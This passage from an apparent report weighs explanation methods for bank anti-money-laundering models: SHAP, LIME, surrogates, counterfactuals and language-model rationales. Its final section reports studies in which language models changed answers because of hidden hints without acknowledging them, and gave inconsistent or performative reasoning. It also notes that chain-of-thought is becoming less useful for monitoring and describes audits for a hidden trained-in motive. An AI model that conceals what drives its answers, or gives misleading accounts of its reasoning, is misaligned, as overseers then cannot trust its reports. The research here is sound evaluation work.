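The baseline is the average output over all four patterns, 0.75. Filling in the first input before the second raises the expected output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1, while filling it in after the second lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so the first input gets an attribution of zero. The second input gets the whole 0.25 difference between the output and the baseline, although changing that input would not affect the output.

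SHAP has correctly divided the gap between 1 and the average of 0.75, and the first input closes none of that gap on average, so "refutation" is too strong a word for this example. It does show that a zero should not be read as "this did not matter". *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of v. An input that never affects v always gets zero, but an input can also get zero because its effects cancel.

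*The Explanation Game* (2025) accepts that the fault lies in v, not in Shapley's formula, and proposes a different v that equals 1 if fixing the inputs in S is enough to guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise. According to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé et al., 2025), changes to SHAP along these lines avoid all the known failures, and some limitations of existing software can be fixed with negligible loss of speed.

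In the three-input example, cash and the wire together guarantee the alert, and neither is enough without the other. The new scores are therefore 0.5 for cash, 0.5 for the wire and 0 for account age. These are better than the SHAP scores, because account age had no effect on whether there was an alert. But a model that raised an alert for either cash or a wire would give this customer the same scores. Without the wire, that model would still have raised an alert, whereas the bank's model would not have.

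Létoffé and colleagues also compared the rankings from the new scores with SHAP's, using a 0-to-1 measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top few inputs. For boosted trees on three data sets, the average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.43. That is very low, but sampling error may explain some of the gap, because they ran SHAP's general sampling method on those trees instead of TreeSHAP. The comparison also uses the new scores as the standard, which SHAP's defenders could reject.

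### The case for SHAP on tree models

Most of the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues do not carry over directly to a tree-based model like OCBC's. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) come closer to covering such a model in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They imagine someone who knows the general type of model and learns the score and then the explanation. The explanation is informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than before.

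By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general. It becomes informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow, meaning it applies only a few tests before reaching an answer. For a model that simply adds up separate effects, SHAP recovers those effects.

There is a reasonable defence of SHAP for some tree models. The bank can compute the values without sampling, and if it keeps the trees shallow and discloses this, the values carry information. The defence weakens as the ensemble grows, because a sum of many shallow trees can behave like one very deep tree, and the result for a single shallow tree does not automatically apply to the ensemble.

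The other improvement is to report interactions separately instead of dividing them among the inputs. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) breaks a tree ensemble's output into an effect for each input, an effect for each pair, and so on. In the three-input example with the all-zero baseline, the same idea gives 0.15 for cash, 0.10 for the wire, 0.10 for the new account and 0.40 for cash and a wire together. These four numbers distinguish the bank's model from the other two in the table.

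### Rankings that change with the method or the model

Data scientists often compute several attributions for the same output and find that they conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. Two explanations might rank different inputs highest, or the same input might count for a decision in one and against it in the other.

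The team then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and images. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When the team showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people in the field, 86 per cent of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide between them.

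Four of the six methods need a model with gradients, which tree ensembles lack, so a bank like OCBC has fewer to choose from. Two methods that disagree may both be right about different things, as the two baselines were. But if the bank's file contains only one ranking, an examiner cannot know that another standard method would have ranked a different input first.

Replacing a model with an equally accurate one can also change the feature attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows why SHAP values can differ in this way between a linear model and a tree model. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the input's distance from its average, so the other inputs cannot affect it, whereas in a tree model they can. The US guidance on model risk allows a bank to validate a complex model by benchmarking it against another one. A close match in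 scores would be some evidence that the model predicts well, but not that the two models have similar attributions.

Even retraining the same type of model on the same data can change the ranking. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of closely related inputs can be faithful, stable (unchanged by retraining) and complete (including every input) at once. In their proof, two equally good models rely on two related inputs in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of the models.

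They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie where the models disagree, which reduces reversals to below 1 per cent.

Averaging feature attributions over 25 models is more useful for a supervisor than for a customer. A bank that tells its supervisor that the ratio of money in to money out is the main driver of its model's scores should know whether next month's retraining will reverse that. But only one of the models scored the customer, so that model's ranking, though unstable, describes the procedure applied to her more accurately than the average does.

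### What attributions can contribute to each duty

When an analyst prepares a report of suspicions for the FIU, she can use the attributions to decide which transactions in the file to check first. With the all-zero baseline, she looks at the deposits and then the wire, and finds what she needs for the report. With the restaurant baseline, she starts with the wire and may treat the deposits as background. The bank can reduce this risk by showing her the transactions next to the attributions, and by listing cash and the wire as a pair.

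Whichever baseline the bank uses, "cash deposits: +0.35" describes how such deposits affect the model's output. It is not itself a ground for suspicion, and the grounds have to come from the facts in the file.

Attributions are most useful to the people who validate a model and to the supervisor who reviews their work. Averaged over thousands of customers, they can reveal that an input matters when it should not, such as the phone code. An unexpectedly large value is a good reason to investigate. A small value is only weak evidence that the model does not depend on the input, since it could also result from a peer-group baseline, an effect split among several inputs, or effects that cancel out. To show that the model does not depend on the phone code, the bank should change the code for many customers and check whether their scores change.

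Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the insurance supervisors' association would let supervisors require explanation tools such as Shapley values as a condition of using complex AI, while recognising the tools' limits. A bank supervisor that did the same would need to ask for the assumptions behind the attributions as well as a chart. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only alongside its assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For a monitoring model, the essential items are probably the baseline, whether the Shapley values are marginal or conditional, and how interactions are treated. The bank should settle these before it sees the results.

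The customer's right is the hardest to satisfy with an attribution. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court suggested that a company might explain how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one cannot in general infer this from SHAP values, and the three models above are a small example. A customer who is told "Your cash deposits contributed 0.35" cannot tell whether she would have had an alert without them.

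If the secrecy rules allowed it, the bank could send her a fuller and much more useful statement: "Your score was 0.80. A customer with no such deposits, no such wire and an older account would have scored 0.05. The deposits added 0.15, the wire 0.10 and the new account 0.10. The combination of the deposits and the wire added another 0.40. We review scores of 0.65 or more." She could then calculate the score for any combination of these factors.

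That works because the model has three inputs and one interaction. Ten inputs form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and OCBC's model has 280 inputs. If a bank with such a model leaves out most of the interactions, the explanation no longer describes the procedure the bank applied. Listing them all would give the customer something close to the complex formula that the Court said was not enough.

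## Surrogate models and counterfactual explanations

A bank that cannot explain its model directly can fit a simpler surrogate model that imitates it, and explain the surrogate instead. The surrogate's value depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the original model's. A counterfactual explanation uses the original model and identifies a change to the input that would have altered the decision. Anyone who can run the model can check this claim, but the explanation leaves out almost everything else the model does.

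### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain single outputs of any model that someone can run. It has three steps:

1. Perturb: the software makes many altered copies of the customer, each with some features switched off, and runs them through the model.
2. Weight: each copy z gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the customer. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
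3. Fit: the software finds the linear model g that minimises Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where f is the original model. It uses only a few features, so that a person can read the result.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. With three inputs, the software can use all eight patterns instead of a sample. If they all count equally, the best linear surrogate is

−0.05 + 0.35C + 0.30W + 0.10N

These coefficients equal the SHAP values with the all-zero baseline, because both methods split the 0.40 evenly between cash and the wire. Now suppose each changed input divides a copy's weight by nine. Around the customer who scored 0.80, the surrogate becomes −0.27 + 0.51C + 0.46W + 0.10N. As the width shrinks further, the coefficient for cash approaches 0.55, which is how far the score falls if this customer's cash deposits are removed and nothing else changes. LIME can therefore give cash a coefficient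 anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55, depending on the width, a setting the analyst will probably never see.

Changing the width of the region around a point where a surrogate is fitted can even reverse the explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fitted straight lines to a wavy score curve around one point, and the line sloped up at some widths and down at others. They compare this to giving directions to a driver who wants to go north, where the right answer depends on how far the driver is going, because a road that starts out northwards may double back.

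Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the explanation matches the model on the altered copies of the case and showing the result to the user. A bank could print that figure beside every explanation with almost no extra effort.

LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanation for one post gave weight to the word "Posting", which came from the message header. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A monitoring model that relied on a similar coincidence in the bank's records might look just as accurate, but a few LIME explanations could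 be enough to make a validator suspicious.

### How well LIME fits in practice

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) consider LIME's default width, three quarters of the square root of the number of inputs, too large to be truly local. They compared surrogates with the original models at 50,000 artificial points around each case, on five standard data sets. For random forests at the default width, LIME's typical error was 0.376 on wine data and 0.247 on diabetes data, where the model's output is a probability between 0 and 1. An error of that size would make LIME useless for judging whether a customer was near an alert threshold of 0.8. At a width of 0.1, the errors fell to 0.041 and 0.072, but the explanation then covers only customers almost identical to the one being explained.

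Shrestha and colleagues also tried a surrogate made of straight segments, which can bend where the segments join. Its error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's on average. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because that method learned from points drawn in the same way as the test points. Surrogates are also meant to be readable, and having many segments makes them harder to read.

Another common complaint is that LIME's explanations change from run to run because the altered copies are random. The evidence is mixed. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), ordinary LIME gave nearly identical explanations on repeated runs but described the model poorly, with a fidelity of only 0.297 on Californian house prices, compared with 0.960 for a surrogate built from a small neural tree. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) uses a different stability index, gives LIME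 between 0.64 and 0.79 on German credit data, depending on the tree ensemble, and finds it less stable than SHAP.

That does not make SHAP more faithful. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that both methods had a 6 per cent violation rate on a faithfulness test with the house-price data. On wine-quality data, the rate was 20 per cent for LIME and 26 per cent for SHAP. Because the results depend so much on the data set, a bank cannot use a fidelity figure from the literature and has to measure its own.

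A fidelity figure also needs a definition, because some researchers use "fidelity" for a test that removes features and measures how much the prediction changes. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), removing the three features that LIME ranked highest shifted a boosted tree model's prediction by nearly the same amount as removing 82. The top three may have accounted for nearly all of the effect, or the ranking may have meant little. Either way, the result does not measure how well LIME's linear model reproduced the boosted tree model's scores.

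### Global surrogates and rare alerts

To build a global surrogate, a bank runs its model on a large set of customers, records the outputs, and trains a simple model, often a decision tree, to predict those outputs instead of the real outcomes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks.

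A tree can even copy an ensemble perfectly. The survey describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that finds the smallest single tree with the same output as the ensemble for every possible input. They called the results "born-again trees". The search is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all large cases, and *PACE* (2026) points out that the exact tree may still be very large. So a bank with a big ensemble usually has to choose between an exact tree that nobody can read and a readable one that is sometimes wrong. (If a small tree did match the ensemble, the bank could simply use the tree, which is close to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models.)

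How much the errors matter depends on where they fall. The equally weighted linear surrogate looks good on average:

| C | W | N | Model | Surrogate | Same decision at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | yes |
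| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | yes |

The surrogate explains about 85 per cent of the variance in the scores and matches the model on seven of the eight decisions. But only two patterns raise an alert, and the surrogate misses one of them.

The problem is worse in a real bank, where the patterns are not equally common. Suppose one customer in ten has each feature, independently of the others. The best linear surrogate for this population is about 0.05 + 0.19C + 0.14W + 0.10N. It explains about 82 per cent of the variance and agrees with the model on 99 per cent of customers, but its highest possible score is 0.48, so it never raises an alert. Alerts at OCBC are rare enough that a surrogate always predicting "no alert" would agree with the bank's model more than 99 per cent of the time.

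Engineers have the same difficulty when they use surrogates to estimate how often a physical system will fail. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) proves that the surrogate's contribution to the error depends on its accuracy near the boundary between failure and safety rather than its overall accuracy. For a monitoring model, the equivalent region is the set of customers who score close to the alert threshold.

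Fidelity can also drop sharply for unusual cases. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on Californian house prices using only the middle 80 per cent of areas by income, then fitted a linear surrogate. The surrogate explained about 65 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs for those areas, but only 29 per cent in the poorest tenth. It did as well in the richest tenth as in the middle, so fidelity does not always drop for unusual cases, and both tails had to be tested to find where it did.

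A second experiment by Eshbaugh suggests that a supervisor may misjudge a model's quality from a surrogate, even one that closely matches the model's outputs. On medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate explained 92 per cent of the variance in a neural network's outputs but only 67 per cent of the variance in the actual costs. The network explained 87 per cent of the variance in costs, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78 per cent. The surrogate had therefore lost the network's advantage over a simple model. If a bank replaced its rules with a complex model because the model catches combinations that the rules miss, a simple surrogate is likely to leave out those combinations.

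A supervisor who accepts a surrogate as a rough account of how the system works should therefore ask for its fidelity on alerts, on customers just below the threshold, and on groups such as new accounts. *ReasonX* (2026) describes reporting a surrogate tree's fidelity separately for each leaf, the end point that holds the tree's prediction. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) defines a "maximum fidelity gap", the difference between a surrogate's average fidelity and its fidelity for the worst-served group. A bank could calculate both measures for its existing model without knowing which customers were laundering money.

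Surrogates are much less useful for the other duties. Their coefficients give an FIU nothing to investigate. A customer with the cash deposits, the wire and an older account would learn from the linear surrogate that she scored 0.60 and triggered no alert, when the bank's model scored her 0.70 and triggered one. This explanation would describe a procedure the bank never applied to her, and a local surrogate has the same defect wherever it fits the model poorly.

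### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain a decision without conveying the model's internal logic. Their explanations take the form "you got score p because these variables had these values; with those other values, and everything else unchanged, you would have got score p′". To find one, the software looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

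λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the person would have wanted, and d measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The software raises λ until the altered case scores close enough to y′.

The counterfactual then depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and their race. With an ordinary squared distance, the search proposed values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data contained only 0 and 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed changing one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Dividing each change by the input's typical spread fixed this, and the explanations became short statements about the exam score.

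Their measure of spread, the median absolute deviation, is hard to apply to money-laundering data. It is zero for any input that has the same value for more than half of customers, such as the number of wires abroad, and computing the distance would then mean dividing by zero. A bank has to pick another scale, and that choice will affect which counterfactual is smallest.

For some of the law students, the smallest change also included a change of race, which proved that the network's prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. For the customer with the foreign phone code, "with a domestic phone number you would have scored 0.40" would reveal the fault immediately, but a counterfactual about her deposits could be equally true and would hide it.

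### Several true answers

The customer who scored 0.80 has two equally small counterfactuals, one without the cash deposits and one without the wire transfer, so someone at the bank or the software's developer chooses which to report.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 counterfactuals to choose from for each person in a credit data set with 20 features. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted tree model also held for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. So a bank cannot assume that counterfactuals computed on a simpler surrogate hold for the model that raised the alert.

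There are several reasonable rules for choosing the smallest change, and they can select different explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman refused a loan. Of five candidate explanations, the one that changes the fewest features changes her income and her gender. The one with the smallest total distance after rescaling gives her €1,000 more income, a permanent job and one more year of age, and omits gender. Any way of breaking ties is also arbitrary. Hinns and colleagues recommend standardised procedures that others can reproduce, which in practice means that the bank fixes the distance measure and the tie-breaking rule before it sees any results.

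Wachter and colleagues preferred to give people several different counterfactuals. In the three-input example, this takes only two sentences, and a reader needs both to see that cash and the wire mattered jointly. When there are 100 counterfactuals, someone still has to choose which ones to present.

A bank can rule out some candidate counterfactuals because they describe no possible customer. The literature calls this requirement plausibility, meaning that the altered case is realistic, not that a reader finds the explanation convincing. To meet it, a bank can keep values within the range it has seen. It can also remove actual payments and recompute every input that depends on them, instead of changing the inputs one at a time, so that they stay consistent.

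### Payments that an investigator can look up

Another advantage of removing payments is that an investigator can check the explanation against the account. For this reason, Abolfadl prefers counterfactuals of the form "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold" to feature attributions. The investigator can see whether the two payments exist and who received the money. If the software had confused incoming with outgoing payments, as Abolfadl's once did, the error would be obvious.

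A counterfactual about an aggregate gives her no such starting point. For example, it might state that there would have been no alert if the ratio of money out to money in had been 0.80 instead of 0.97. She can recompute the 0.97 if she knows exactly how the ratio is defined, but nothing in the account corresponds to the 0.80. Many different sets of payments would have produced a ratio of 0.80, and the counterfactual does not identify any of them as suspicious.

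Even a counterfactual that names payments can mislead an investigator, because it names as few as possible. The FFIEC gives the example of a rule for cash transactions of $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. Ten deposits of $3,100 come to $31,000 and trigger it. Removing any one of them leaves $27,900 and no alert, so there are ten equally small counterfactuals, each naming a single unremarkable deposit, even though the grounds for suspicion are all ten together. A bank could avoid this by showing the analyst every payment that appears in any of the smallest counterfactuals. She would then see the ten deposits here, and the cash and the wire for the 0.80 customer. These are the transactions an FIU needs to know about, although she would still have to work out whether they had an innocent explanation.

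The supervisor needs evidence from more than single cases. Wachter and colleagues concede that individual counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for bias. Changing the same input for thousands of customers provides some of that evidence, and *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* studies the effect of a protected feature from this perspective. It gives the example of international students, who may have new accounts and cross-border payments for good reasons. Changing only a student's nationality would leave the new account and the foreign payments in place, so the test might show no effect even if the model flagged such students constantly. The bank would have to decide which other inputs should also change, which depends partly on which of them it judges to be legitimate signs of risk.

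A bank that does not want to archive every version of its model can compute the counterfactuals when it makes each decision. Abolfadl's search took milliseconds on a laptop processor, so computing time is not much of an excuse for a model of that size.

### Contesting a decision without instructing a launderer

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two purposes for which a customer might want a counterfactual. The first is recourse, which means learning what to change to get a better decision next time. The second is contestability, which means having enough information to demand that the bank revoke a decision it has already made. Both are legitimate when a bank refuses a loan, but offering recourse after a laundering alert means advising the customer on how to avoid detection.

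Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals help people contest decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued that they do, since a customer who learns that her low income mattered can object that the bank has her income wrong. Huang and Grote reply that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to discover errors in data or computation. Suppose the bank had wrongly recorded a domestic transfer as a wire abroad. The customer would spot the mistake if the bank told her that there would have been no alert without the wire. If the bank instead told her the same about her cash deposits, which she did make, she would not discover the mistake, even though this statement is also true of the model. The EU's highest court has suggested that information of this kind may be a sufficient explanation.

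Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The customer could then ask about the wire herself, but a launderer with the same right would need only three questions to learn which changes would avoid an alert. Wachter and colleagues thought that a reasonable limit on the number of counterfactuals would make gaming less likely. That may hold for credit, where a person who raises their income to get a loan has usually become a better borrower. But a single counterfactual is enough to show a launderer that he should drop the wire, and he would still be a launderer after dropping it. A data protection authority that tests the explanation on the customer's behalf could also check the recorded wire against the bank's payment records.

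## Rationales written by language models

Feature attributions, surrogate models and counterfactuals each have a fixed form, so a reader knows what kind of claim they make. Prose can mix facts about a customer, claims about a model and a recommendation in one sentence. What it can get wrong depends on the job the bank gives the language model:

- A language model that decides reads the alert and the customer file, recommends whether to escalate, and writes out its reasoning. The reasoning is unfaithful if something else produced the recommendation.
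- A language model that narrates turns another model's attributions into sentences, as at OCBC. It can misreport the attributions, and the attributions can themselves misdescribe the model that raised the alert.
- A language model that drafts a suspicious activity report (SAR) writes about the customer and need not mention any model. Its draft can be false about the account, or can give reasons that nobody at the bank had.

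### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Most of the evidence on language models that make decisions comes from exam questions, not bank alerts. These models often write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text before the answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. Researchers test whether this text reflects what drove the answer by giving a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

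Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this kind of test to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models changed their answers in response to cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning those cues in their reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length does not show that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

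Those rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other language models did.

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. A bank can run such models on its own computers, which keeps customer data in the building. Across 498 questions, the hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model judged that the reasoning had acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Young also ran a rougher keyword search on the reasoning and on the final answer separately. The results for five of the models were:

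| Model | Acknowledged the hint, as judged | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in one study and 74.8 per cent in the other. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scoring method alone can change the result greatly. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a method starting with a keyword search gave an average of 97.3 per cent, while the judging model gave 53.9 per cent. Many models evidently mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer. A vendor's claim that its model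 is "85 per cent faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor also explains how it tested the model.

OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B to write its explanations. In Young's test, this model's final answers never mentioned the hint. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they acknowledge in their reasoning, but the answers may have left out the hint simply because short answers to exam questions have little room for reasons. In either case, a bank that files the final text and deletes the reasoning may lose the only record of what influenced the model.

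Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Bank files contain a lot of material similar to the second kind, such as a colleague's note on an earlier alert. A language model could base its decision on that note but write a rationale that mentions only the deposits.

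### Inconsistent answers without planted hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports tests without false hints, which a bank might say nobody plants in its files. The tests used ordinary questions in two opposite forms. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and its stated reasoning compared the two hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, and its stated reasoning was now that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

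The team tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors fit a wider bias towards "yes" or "no". The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Some of these pairs may not reflect unfaithful reasoning, because rewording a question can change which facts a model retrieves. But the team found signs of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

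Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on this test but badly on Anthropic's. These results are compatible because consistent answers are necessary for faithful reasoning but not sufficient. For example, a bank could test its model by asking which of two customers to investigate first, then asking again with their order swapped. A model that always picked the foreign customer would pass, whatever reasons it wrote.

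### Using a rationale to predict other decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that hint tests become less useful as models improve and stop falling for the hints. They propose that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their measure compares the reader's accuracy with and without the explanation:

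gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 80 per cent of decisions correctly without the explanations and 84 per cent with them, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20 per cent of the possible improvement.

This test is closer to a bank's work than exam questions are. The team turned seven data sets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing, into short descriptions of people or situations. Each model made a yes-or-no decision and explained it. Five other language models then acted as readers and predicted the original model's decision in real cases that differed in one or two features. This could catch the problem in the three-input example, where a reader who saw the rationale that put the new account first would probably predict, wrongly, no alert for the same customer with an older account.

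Models' explanations of their own decisions helped for all 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with gains between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. They also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decisions, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's account of its own decision can contain information that an outside observer lacks.

Still, the explanations achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and about 6 to 15 per cent of them led all five readers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the team swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have missed the role of gender. Such cases were not typical,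 however. In the income data, misleading explanations were associated more often with changes in education and occupation than with changes in sex or race.

These models are already several versions old, and there is little comparable data on newer ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety framework reports do not cover it systematically. A bank that buys one of these models will probably have to run its own tests.

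### Tasks that need the reasoning

Defenders of written reasoning can object that hint tests use questions a model could answer without writing anything else. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If a model needs to write down a running total to add up a long list of deposits, the total has to appear in the text, and an error in it will affect the answer.

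Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by removing or altering parts of it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the missing or altered text. Young describes an earlier study of Claude models that cut the chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

Triage includes work that may need written steps, such as checking whether cash deposits over 15 days add up to $30,000, and work that may not, such as judging whether the pattern looks suspicious. The bank has to account for that judgement. A model can also settle on an answer early and keep writing, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls "performative" reasoning. A correct sum in the text would then give unearned credibility to a verdict that the model didn't reach through the written steps.

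The defence may also weaken as models improve, because a model that can do more without writing needs to include less in its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

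### Turning internal activity into text

An alternative to reading a model's written reasoning is to read its internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a language model. One copy does the task, and the researchers record its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A second copy turns an activation into text. A third tries to rebuild the original activation from that text alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

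In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their method's training does not explicitly reward text that is faithful or even readable. But they found that the text became more informative during training. In one test, an auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the method and less than 3 per cent without it.

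That is an improvement, but still a failure in at least 85 per cent of attempts. Anthropic warns that the text sometimes contains invented details. Those about the input are easy to catch by checking the input, but invented claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and try to confirm what they find by other means. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) also report incomplete and hallucinated descriptions from such methods in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their alternative rebuilds the source text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions about the rebuilt text, which people can inspect.

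Lindsey writes that such tools now support monitors Anthropic runs in production but are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They are even less reliable as proof of why a bank's model escalated a particular customer. A bank would also need access to the model's activations, which it has if it runs an open model itself but generally lacks if it sends customer files to a vendor's model.

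### Checking a triage rationale against the file

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* tests a system in which a language model both decides how to handle alerts and writes the rationale. The software first collects a small set of evidence, each item with an identifier: policy documents, customer details, the alert's trigger, transactions and similar past cases. The model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It must cite items from the set for its claims and list contrary and missing evidence. If a checking program finds citations of items that do not exist or figures that do not match the records, it rejects them and the model tries again.

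The system then tests whether the stated reasons matter to the recommendation. It changes a fact that the rationale relies on, or removes a cited item, and runs the language model again. The study compared the full system with two simpler versions:

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited items that exist | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
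| Sentences that match their cited evidence | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Alerts with a valid change that flips the result | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness when cited evidence is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Rate of numerical errors | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Rate of invented policy | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

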